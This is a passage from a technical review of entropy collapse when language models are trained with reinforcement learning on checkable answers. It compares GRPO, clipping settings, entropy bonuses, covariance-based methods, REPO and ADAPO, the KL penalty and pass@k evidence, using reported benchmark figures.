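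Entropy fell sharply at the start of every experiment and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added little.

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula described the relation between accuracy R and average token entropy H:

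R = b − a·exp(H)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each model and training set. Exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. It is 1.45 when H is 0.37 and 1 when H is zero, so a model that starts at 0.37 can gain at most 0.45a in accuracy, reaching a ceiling of b − a.

The formula fitted more than 200 measurements per run with only these two constants. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 15% of training and predicted the rest, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve on the same model. The constants changed smoothly with model size, which suggests that researchers could predict a larger model's ceiling from experiments on small ones.

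Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither affected the other. The formula's good fit therefore does not show that the improvement depends on losing entropy. A better test is to keep entropy from falling, which Jin and colleagues did with an entropy bonus whose weight adjusted automatically to hold entropy near its starting level. Their model scored 34.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.4% for a model whose entropy collapsed. The formula therefore describes training without measures to maintain entropy and does not set a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with data from a different policy.

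### Why likely tokens lower entropy

The explanation that Cui and colleagues give for the fall starts from the entropy gradient behind A3C's bonus, which is −π(a)(log π(a) + H) for the logit of action a. If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δ(a), the total change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) (log π(a) + H) Δ(a)

The average of log π(a) over the policy is −H, so the bracket is the amount by which a token's log-probability exceeds the average. Multiplying one quantity's deviation from its average by another quantity, and averaging the result, gives the covariance of the two. Therefore

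ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δ(a) )

Entropy falls when a small update raises the logits of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones, whatever caused the update.

A further step connects the formula to rewards. Cui and colleagues, who adapted part of the derivation from Jiacai Liu, assume that every token in every state has a logit of its own. An exact policy-gradient step then changes the logit of a by ηπ(a)A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) the advantage. Natural policy gradient changes it by ηA(a). The two results are

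ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a)A(a) )

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), A(a) )

Suppose the next word in a solution is "so" with probability 0.90, "then" with probability 0.08 and "wait" with probability 0.02. The entropy is 0.375. The model samples one of these words, the finished answer is correct, and the learning rate times the advantage is 0.1. A REINFORCE update raises the sampled word's logit by 0.1(1 − π) and lowers each of the others by 0.1π:

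| Word | Probability | log π + H | Logit change if the model wrote "so" | Logit change if the model wrote "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.90 | +0.27 | +0.010 | −0.090 |
| then | 0.08 | −2.15 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| wait | 0.02 | −3.54 | −0.002 | +0.098 |

If the model wrote "so", the covariance is 0.9 × 0.27 × 0.010 + 0.08 × 2.15 × 0.008 + 0.02 × 3.54 × 0.002, or about 0.004, and entropy falls by that amount. If it wrote "wait", the covariance is about −0.027, and entropy rises by 0.027. Reinforcing a rare word raises entropy because it takes probability from the dominant one.

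For a given token, training on a wrong answer moves entropy in the opposite direction from training on a correct one. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts updates into four kinds. Entropy falls when training reinforces a likely token or discourages a rare one, and it rises when training reinforces a rare token or discourages a likely one.

One sample of "wait" raises entropy about seven times as much as one sample of "so" lowers it, but the model samples "so" 45 times as often. If all three words had the same advantage, the samples' effects on entropy would cancel on average. Entropy falls because the likely words also tend to be the better ones, since a pretrained model's more probable answers are more often correct.

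This fits what Cui and colleagues observed when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. The covariance was largest early in training, when entropy fell fastest, and it stayed positive afterwards. It was also larger on easy problems than on hard ones, where the model's confidence is less predictive of which answer is right.

A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 over the top 0.2%. Those top tokens contributed about 0.006 to the overall average, and negative contributions from other tokens brought it down to 0.003. Cui and colleagues designed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, to restrict the updates on such tokens.

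### The dispute over the covariance account

Cui and colleagues tested their account by treating each whole answer as one action and plotting its covariance alongside the fall in entropy. The two curves had very similar shapes. Later measurements disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy:

| Study | What it compared with the change in entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Covariance of an answer's log-probability with its advantage | Similar curves |
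| Jin and colleagues | Covariance of a token's log-probability with its advantage, in both versions | Weak correlations |
| Hao and colleagues | Cui and colleagues' token-level estimate | Rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Hao and colleagues | Their own estimate | Rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Yu and colleagues | Covariance of a token's log-probability with its measured logit change | Rank correlation of 0.99; correct direction in 42 of 44 cases |

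Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance throughout five training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They hypothesize, plausibly, that the optimizer explains the weak correlations. The theory assumes that each logit moves in proportion to its gradient, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to its recent gradients.

Hao and colleagues found a different fault. The token-level estimate compares a token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch, while the formula uses the average in the same state. If the batch average is −0.3, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a lower log-probability, −0.69, so it looks rare and reinforcing it seems to raise entropy. But if the alternatives are 50 tokens with a probability of 1% each, it is by far the most likely token in its state, and reinforcing it lowers entropy.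 Hao and colleagues' own estimate uses the entropy of each state and accounts for clipping. It does much better, although its ordinary correlation with the measured change is only about 0.4.

Yu and colleagues got their far better result with a different test. They trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six methods, saved checkpoints (copies of the model) during training, and measured how much the logit of every token in the vocabulary changed from one checkpoint to the next. The covariance with those changes correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of the 44 cases, and the median error in the predicted size of the change was 12.7%. Predicting the size is the harder test, because always guessing a fall would get most directions right if entropy fell between most checkpoints.

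These results are compatible because they come from tests of different steps of the argument. Yu and colleagues tested whether the entropy change follows from the logit changes, and their data confirm that this mathematical approximation stays accurate even over the many updates between checkpoints. Jin and colleagues and Hao and colleagues tested whether the advantages predict the entropy change, which also requires the advantages to predict the logit changes. In a real network, an update for one text changes the logits for many others, and the optimizer and clipping also change the step. The covariance therefore reliably describes how entropy fell once the logit changes are known, but computing it from the advantages alone gives a poor forecast.

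Yu and colleagues' evidence is also narrower than 44 cases would suggest, because the cases come from 11 runs on one model family, with one random seed. The runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Yu and colleagues excluded a twelfth run, in which the model broke down and almost stopped giving answers in the required format.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues supports the role of advantages more directly, without relying on either formula. They trained one model only on tokens whose advantage was zero or positive, and another only on tokens whose advantage was zero or negative. Entropy started at about 0.37 in both, then fell to 0.015 in the first and rose to 0.88 in the second. Models mostly sample likely tokens, so rewarding those tokens concentrates the policy and penalizing them spreads it out. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on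 only correct or only wrong answers.

### What clipping does to entropy

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule, usually with limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. As in the three-action example, the upper limit mainly restricts rare choices. Hao and colleagues found that clipping mostly affected low-probability tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run.

Clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy because it stops training from further reinforcing rare tokens in correct answers. Entropy rises when clipping happens at the lower limit, which keeps training from further suppressing rare tokens in wrong answers.

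Park and colleagues isolated these effects mathematically by assuming random rewards. If advantages are symmetric around zero and have nothing to do with the answers, updates without clipping leave entropy unchanged on average, to a first approximation. With clipping, the change under natural policy gradient is proportional to

p (S_low − H) − q (S_high − H)

where p and q are the probabilities that a token has passed the lower or the upper limit, and S_low and S_high are the averages of −log π for those tokens. The average of −log π over all tokens is H, so each bracket is positive if the clipped tokens are rarer than usual. The first term then raises entropy and the second lowers it.

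The brackets need not be positive for every policy. Park and colleagues attribute the brackets' signs to the way a pretrained model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Like Cui and colleagues, they assume a separate logit for every token in every state, and they replace AdamW with simpler update rules in their analysis.

Park and colleagues found that training on random rewards consistently reduced entropy in models from several families. Clipping can therefore reduce a model's entropy even when there is nothing to learn. They think this helps explain earlier reports that random rewards improved benchmark scores, mainly for Qwen models.

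DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, uses this asymmetry. It raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token that starts at 1% and reaches the limit in ten successive rounds then grows to about 12% instead of 6%. Jin and colleagues compared several choices of limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again starting from an entropy of about 0.37:

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy |
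|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 (DAPO's setting) | 0.539 |
| 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 0.047 |
| None | None | 0.067 |

All the changes go in the direction the theory predicts. But entropy fell to 0.067 even without clipping, so clipping cannot be the main cause of the collapse. Removing both limits helps much less than raising only the upper one, probably because the lower limit no longer protects rare tokens in wrong answers.

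DAPO's setting pushed entropy above its starting level, and nothing in the rule stops it from rising further. Cui and colleagues found that the setting raised entropy and accuracy early in training, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. Its effect on final accuracy is mixed. In Cui and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 38.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 47.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one, while Jin and colleagues found that it fell from 45.0% to 44.0% on their mathematics benchmarks. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko et al., 2026) proposes a method that adapts the two limits during training.

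### Repeated updates and narrow data

GRPO usually splits each batch of answers into several parts and makes one update with each. The first update changes the policy, so the answers used in later updates are off-policy, meaning that they come from an older version of the model.

Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch. With the standard limits, final entropy was 0.118 with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With DAPO's upper limit, entropy was rising, and more updates made it rise faster. Additional updates therefore amplify the existing trend in entropy. More updates also improved the reward on the training problems, but average accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by less than one percentage point.

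These runs do not show how much of the effect comes from using old answers, because more updates per batch also mean more updates in total, which would speed up the change in entropy even if every answer were fresh. In the run with one update per batch, the probability ratios were always 1 at the moment of the update, so clipping never applied, but entropy still fell by about two-thirds.

Training on fewer problems also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues sorted about 17,000 mathematics problems into 1,000 clusters of similar ones and built smaller training sets from the largest clusters. They compared these with random selections of the same size, using one update per batch:

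| Problems | Final entropy, similar problems | Final entropy, random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The model trained on the full set ended with an entropy of 0.118. Jin and colleagues conclude that less diverse data makes the collapse worse. Similar problems did lead to lower entropy at four of the five sizes, but they led to higher entropy at 5,031 problems, and the differences between the two columns are small. The number of problems had a much larger effect, especially when it dropped from 1,246 to 616.

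## Entropy bonuses and their substitutes in language-model training

The obvious remedy for entropy collapse is the entropy bonus that A3C used on Atari. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, added it to GRPO with three small models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average scores in percent:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
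|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.7 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B | 50.3 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.9 | 51.4 | 51.5 |

The bonus never raised the score by as much as one percentage point. Shen gives one score per method, from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so chance could account for gains this small. But with the two smaller models, training with the bonus reached GRPO's best score in 14% and 9% fewer GPU-hours.

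### Two bounds on what entropy can do

Shen offers a theory of why the bonus helps so little. Like Mei and colleagues, he assumes a separate logit for every action in every state. His first proposition concerns training without a bonus:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 2H

Here V is the expected reward and H is the entropy of whole answers. A policy with almost no entropy therefore has almost no gradient, so it stops learning even if its answers are wrong.

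The inequality only matters when entropy is extremely low. If the reward is a single 0 or 1 at the end, the gradient's length never exceeds 0.5, so the inequality gives a tighter limit only when H, the entropy of the whole answer, is below 0.25. Jin and colleagues' collapsed model still had an entropy of about 18 over 1,000 tokens.

The same proposition shows that once the gradient has shrunk to ε, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most ε/C, where C is proportional to the probability the policy assigns to its most likely optimal answer. If the policy hardly ever writes an optimal answer, C is tiny, so the policy can be poor even when its gradient is small.

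Shen's second proposition covers training with an entropy bonus. When the gradient of reward plus entropy has shrunk to ε, the shortfall is at most

ε² / (2τC′) + τ (T log|A| − log N)

where T is the maximum answer length in tokens, |A| is the size of the vocabulary, N is the number of optimal answers and C′ is another constant that depends on the policy. The benefit of entropy is that ε now appears squared, which makes a small gradient a stronger guarantee. The second term is the price. It bounds the bias, the reward that the policy may give up in order to stay random, and it grows with both the length of the answer and the logarithm of the vocabulary.

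If there is only one optimal answer, log N is zero. With τ at 0.001, 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the bias term is then 0.001 × 1,000 × log 150,000, or about 11.9. In a game with 100 steps and 18 actions, the same τ gives a bias term of about 0.29. The maximum reward is 1 in both cases. Even 10¹⁰⁰ optimal answers would lower the language model's bias term only to 11.7.

These figures are upper bounds, not measured losses. When the maximum reward is 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so a bound of 11.9 doesn't exclude any outcome. The bound is loose partly because the proof replaces the policy's actual entropy with the highest possible entropy, that of a model choosing tokens uniformly at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average token entropy of 0.37 before reinforcement learning, and using that value would reduce the term to 0.37. The benefit is just as hard to estimate from the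 formula, because C′ shrinks as the lowest probability that the policy gives any token falls and as the number of possible partial answers grows.

A single token better illustrates how vocabulary size could matter. Suppose one token is sensible, and each of the other 149,999 lowers the chance of a correct final answer by only one percentage point, because the model usually recovers from a stray word. By the exp(r/τ) formula, the best policy at τ = 0.001 picks the sensible token only 13% of the time. With 17 alternatives, as on Atari, it would do so 99.9% of the time. The result also changes abruptly with the size of the reduction. If each stray token lowered the chance by two percentage points, the best policy would pick the sensible one 99.97% of the time even with the full vocabulary. It would pick the sensible token about half the time when the reduction equals τ log|A|, which is about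 0.012 here.

### A test with 100,000 actions

Shen tested the argument on a one-step problem with 100,000 actions. Between 1 and 15 of them were optimal and earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. To imitate pretraining, the optimal actions and 500 randomly chosen ones started with higher logits on average. Over 20 runs, the entropy bonus improved on plain policy gradient when there were 10 or 15 optimal actions, but not when there were 1 or 5.

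The result fits the claim that a bonus works poorly when good actions are rare, but the bias term is too small to be the reason. Shen's search selected coefficients of 0.0005 to 0.0007, at which the term is at most 0.008. The rarity of good actions is a more likely cause. A single optimal action would initially appear in about one batch in 580, and the entropy term treats it the same as tens of thousands of equally rare but worthless actions.

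The theory and the language-model experiments also use different entropy bonuses. The second proposition counts each token's effect on later entropy, as soft actor-critic does, whereas the bonus Shen added to GRPO was the kind used in A3C and PPO, which ignores that effect. The two are the same only in one-step problems like this test.

### Fixed coefficients

A constant entropy coefficient usually works well enough in games, but it has often failed to keep a language model's entropy stable. In one of Shen's GRPO runs, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after about 200 updates, and accuracy stopped improving. Jin and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the entropy collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training.

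*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a model that answers questions by calling a search tool. Without a bonus, the model's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. In two later versions with a bonus, entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was too small, and the model produced incoherent text when the coefficient was too large. Verma concludes that no constant value is stable, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training and the bonus does not. A few runs by one practitioner cannot establish this in general, but the token example suggests why the failure can be sudden: a small change in how much a stray token reduces the reward can turn a nearly deterministic best policy into a mostly random one.

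The entropy coefficient can be adjusted during training, as soft actor-critic already did with its automatic temperature. Jin and colleagues used a cruder version, raising the coefficient by a fixed step after each update that left entropy below a target and lowering it by the same step otherwise. They also switched the bonus off whenever entropy was above the target. The method's gain on AIME 2024 mostly disappeared across five mathematics benchmarks, where the model averaged 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for plain GRPO.

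### Entropy over likely tokens

Shen's own method, AEnt, combines an adjustable coefficient with a different measure of entropy. At each position it discards the least likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and rewards their entropy. Pretraining has already made senseless tokens unlikely, so the bonus should encourage the model to choose among plausible ones. An agent learning a game from scratch has had no pretraining, so a low initial probability is not evidence that an action is bad.

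The entropy coefficient follows nearly the same rule as in soft actor-critic, but with a target range instead of a single value. In one experiment, the range was 0.15 to 0.24. At an entropy of 0.05, which is 0.10 below the range, the program raised the coefficient by 0.002 × 0.10, or 0.0002. It also kept the coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009 so that a temporary swing in entropy could not push it too far.

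AEnt averaged 46.8%, 64.4% and 54.2% on the three models, 1.8 to 2.9 points above GRPO. It reached GRPO's best score in 39% and 22% fewer GPU-hours on the two smaller models, but needed more compute than GRPO to reach its own best score.

It isn't clear why AEnt worked. With the first and third models, it discarded the bottom third of the vocabulary, leaving about 100,000 of 150,000 tokens. That lowers log|A| from 11.9 to 11.5, which reduces the bias term for a single optimal answer by about 3%. The model also almost never writes the discarded tokens, so leaving them out should barely change the entropy or its gradient. The adjustable coefficient does not explain the gain either. In a direct comparison, a constant coefficient gave similar accuracy, although entropy rose sharply and the model wrote longer answers with repeated reasoning. In the synthetic test, AEnt helped even with five or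 fewer optimal actions, but there it discarded at least 98% of the actions.

Kang and colleagues also extended their robot-control method, ERA, to language models. ERA guarantees a minimum level of policy entropy without rewarding entropy, so it needs no entropy coefficient.

### Restricting the updates that lower entropy

Several newer methods leave out the entropy term and weaken the updates that reduce entropy. Cui and colleagues based two of them, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on their finding that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely. For each sampled token, both methods subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. If the product is large, the update for that token is expected to lower entropy.

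Clip-Cov randomly selects a small share of the tokens with high products and removes them from the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest products but adds a KL penalty that discourages changes to their probabilities. PPO's clipping also limits individual actions, but based on how far their probabilities have moved. Selecting actions by their expected effect on entropy seems to have no classical counterpart. Hao and colleagues identified the use of batch averages in these products as a weakness of the token-level estimate, so the selection may be imprecise.

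The original results were good, especially for the larger model. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the two methods in an open-source training library, gives these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.8% to 36.8%. After entropy collapsed under GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov.

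Jin and colleagues observed that correct answers drive the collapse, which suggests a simpler approach. Their positive-advantage reweighting multiplies every positive advantage by a weight w between 0 and 1. In the version that performed best, w starts at 0, rises by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 when it is below. This feedback again resembles automatic temperature, but it controls how much the model learns from success.

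This method is similar to an older one, raising the baseline. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and half of a group is right, GRPO's baseline is 0.5. Halving the positive advantages then has the same effect as raising the baseline to 0.67 and taking a somewhat smaller step. Setting w = 0 corresponds to a baseline of 1, and the model learns only from its wrong answers. Chung and colleagues had already found in small problems that a high baseline makes a policy less likely to commit to the actions it has just tried.

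*PAEC* makes a different complaint about the ordinary bonus, which is that it does not determine where in an answer the entropy should go.

*PAEC* (2026) adds that restricting the bonus to supposedly critical tokens may discard useful information at other positions. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also directs learning towards uncertain positions, but does so by increasing each token's advantage by an amount that grows with the token's entropy. A cap keeps the increase below a set fraction of the advantage's size, so a negative advantage cannot become positive. If the fraction is a half, an advantage of 1 can rise to 1.5 at a very uncertain position, and an advantage of −1 can rise to −0.5.

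An entropy-shaped advantage does not push the policy to become more random, because the program treats the entropy as a constant when it computes the gradient. In a correct answer, the extra term reinforces the sampled token more strongly where the model was unsure, which can make the model more certain there. This may be why Jin and colleagues found that the method lowered entropy slightly further than GRPO did. *STARE* (2026) notes that such terms can also cause entropy to oscillate.

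### Comparisons on the same model

Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained only on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Entropy bonus, adjusted coefficient | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
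| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 7.6% |
| Randomly dropping some positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 8.8% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, guided by entropy | 0.187 | 45.7% | 6.9% |
| Entropy-shaped advantages | 0.017 | 45.5% | 11.8% |

Entropy varied almost twentyfold, but math accuracy stayed within about two points. The large gains from Clip-Cov and KL-Cov did not reappear on this model. Clip-Cov was no more accurate than dropping tokens at random, although it preserved more entropy.

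Every method that kept entropy high scored worse on programming. This may be partly because Jin and colleagues tested the models by sampling tokens directly from the policy's probabilities. A more random policy therefore made more random mistakes, and one wrong token can break a program. Shen sharpened the probabilities before sampling, which reduces this disadvantage.

Yu and colleagues found no stable ranking either. Clip-Cov had the highest average score across five benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model, but KL-Cov did with a 7-billion-parameter model. Under another method, GTPO, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, but the larger model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

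Clip-Cov also produced the clearest failure. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at update 3,600 to 0.2% at update 4,000 and never recovered. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt failed, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had few updates left to restrict. But in Verma's search experiments, the version with Clip-Cov was the best of five, although Verma gives conflicting figures for its overall score, 30.8% and about 23.1%.

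### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko et al. point out a practical problem with the ordinary bonus. Computing the entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Their method REPO uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. It replaces the advantage A with

A − β (log π(a) + H)

The bracket is positive for likely tokens and negative for rare ones, so a positive β favors rare tokens. Petrenko et al. prove that one version, REPO-D, has exactly the same average effect as an entropy bonus with weight β. REPO-D is a modern form of Williams and Peng's 1991 method, in which entropy affected learning only through the strings their program sampled.

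The tested version, REPO-R, makes β proportional to the size of the advantage and drops H from the bracket to save computation. At its strongest setting, REPO-R raises the advantage of a token in a correct answer from 1 to 1.20 if the token's probability is 2%, but only to 1.005 if it is 90%. In a wrong answer, the rare token's penalty shrinks from −1 to −0.80. After each round, the program doubles or halves the correction's strength to bring entropy back to its initial level, and it can reverse the correction if entropy is too high.

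ADAPO applies similar feedback to DAPO's clipping. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and moves the upper limit each round by about 5% of its distance from 1, keeping it between 1.2 and 1.32. Both methods steer towards a target entropy, as soft actor-critic does, but neither adjusts the weight of an entropy term in the objective.

Petrenko et al. compared the methods on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Their comparison also includes RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other answers as its baseline and makes a single update with each batch. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, on normal and on challenging tasks:

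| Method | Qwen3-8B, normal | Qwen3-8B, challenging | Qwen3-32B, normal | Qwen3-32B, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 21% | 67% | 46% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus, adjusted coefficient | 48% | 26% | 71% | 49% |
| REPO-R | 49% | 25% | 73% | 54% |
| DAPO | 51% | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| RLOO | 53% | 32% | 77% | 61% |

An ordinary entropy bonus helped here once its coefficient could change. REPO-R was hardly better than the bonus on the smaller model, and its larger lead on the bigger model was within the variation between runs. Without any entropy control, RLOO did as well as ADAPO. Much of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from repairing the damage that repeated updates on old answers cause. Developers can also avoid that damage by not reusing answers, but training is then slower because the system has to wait for new answers before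 each update.

On competition mathematics, the methods performed similarly. With Qwen3-32B, GRPO scored 51% on AIME 2024 and REPO-R scored 49%. Entropy had risen by 40% under GRPO in that setting, so there was no entropy collapse to correct. Petrenko et al. suspect that the Qwen3 models had already been heavily optimized for such problems. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that the value of the bonuses depends heavily on context.

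Rounding errors may cause some entropy collapse. Training software often stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called BF16. For a token with a probability of 2%, neighboring values in this format differ by about 0.016, which makes the ratio of new to old probability inexact. Petrenko et al. showed that the errors inflate the ratio on average, so rare tokens in correct answers reach the upper clipping limit too soon. Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but when the researchers removed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

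### The KL penalty to the reference model

GRPO's original objective also has a KL penalty towards a frozen reference model, as *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. In principle, this penalty avoids the problem that Shen identified. If the reference solves a problem with probability p, the best policy under a penalty of weight β falls short of perfect accuracy by at most

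β log(1/p)

When p is 1% and β is 0.001, the bound is 0.005, compared with 11.9 for the entropy bonus in the earlier example. The bound does not depend on vocabulary size or answer length because the reference model already gives senseless text very little probability.

Many recent recipes nevertheless omit the KL penalty. Petrenko et al. cite several studies in which it limited how much the model could learn, and name DAPO among the methods that removed it for this reason. Jin et al. followed DAPO in omitting it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists restricted reward improvement and unstable optimization among the drawbacks of entropy and KL regularization.

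The small bound is consistent with this because it describes an ideal policy that changes only what the reward requires. Real training also changes a model's style and often makes its answers longer. If every token distribution in a 10,000-token answer diverges from the reference by 0.01, the total divergence is 100. At β = 0.01, the resulting penalty equals the entire reward for a correct answer.

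The penalty is also less necessary when a program checks the answers. In training on human preferences, a second network usually predicts which answers people would like, and its predictions can become unreliable for text unlike its training data. The penalty limits that risk by keeping the model near the reference. A program that compares a number with the known solution does not have this weakness. Removing the penalty also saves the computation needed to run the reference model on every answer.

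Petrenko et al. mention two compromises that some developers have chosen. One ignores the penalty for some tokens, and the other periodically replaces the reference with a newer copy of the model. Replacing the reference limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from the original model.

The case for keeping the penalty rests partly on how it interacts with clipping. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that clipping switches off the reward update once a token in a wrong answer has become sufficiently less likely, while the KL term continues to push its probability back towards the reference. GRPO's usual version changes the log-probability of a sampled token in proportion to

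β (π_ref(a)/π(a) − 1)

If the reference gives a token 2% probability, the push is +β when the policy has reduced it to 1% and −0.5β when the policy has raised it to 4%. The penalty therefore resists the loss of old options more strongly than the growth of new ones. Averaged over the policy's own samples, it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the same argument order that Baker and colleagues used in Minecraft. It would still act in a breakdown like the Clip-Cov run's, where every answer fails and the reward provides no learning signal.

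This argument is based only on the formula, without a comparison of training with and without the penalty. The Minecraft experiments include that comparison, and the agent without the penalty stalled at the simplest items. But those agents had to preserve skills for thousands of steps before those skills led to any reward, whereas a language model that sometimes solves a problem is rewarded for the complete solution from the start.

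Comparisons also depend on implementing the penalty correctly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cautions that differentiating log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) on sampled tokens does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. When the tokens come from the current policy, that derivative averages to zero, for the same reason that a constant baseline does not change the expected REINFORCE gradient. A training run can therefore include a KL term in its loss and report its value at every update, even though the term, on average, does nothing to keep the model near the reference.

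## What language models lose when entropy falls

A language model's entropy can fall because the model has stopped making mistakes or because it has stopped trying answers that would have been right. Only the second is premature convergence. Both happen during training on problems with checkable answers, and average entropy does not show how much each contributes to the fall.

### Few attempts and many

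Comparing a language model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, can give evidence that it settled too early. If the base model sometimes solves a problem that the trained model never solves, training has removed something useful.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because the model has settled on wrong answers to the second problem, which it used to solve occasionally.

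Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

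Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give figures that show where the curves cross. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and sampled 256 answers to each test problem:

| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH500, trained | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
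| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, trained | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |

The difference at k = 256 is 16 problems out of 500 on MATH500 but only two out of 30 on AIME 2025. Verma saw the same crossover with a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model with more varied wrong answers will hit more right answers by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models solved least often. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 rarely solved problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Programming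 problems are hard to pass by guessing, and the curves crossed there too.

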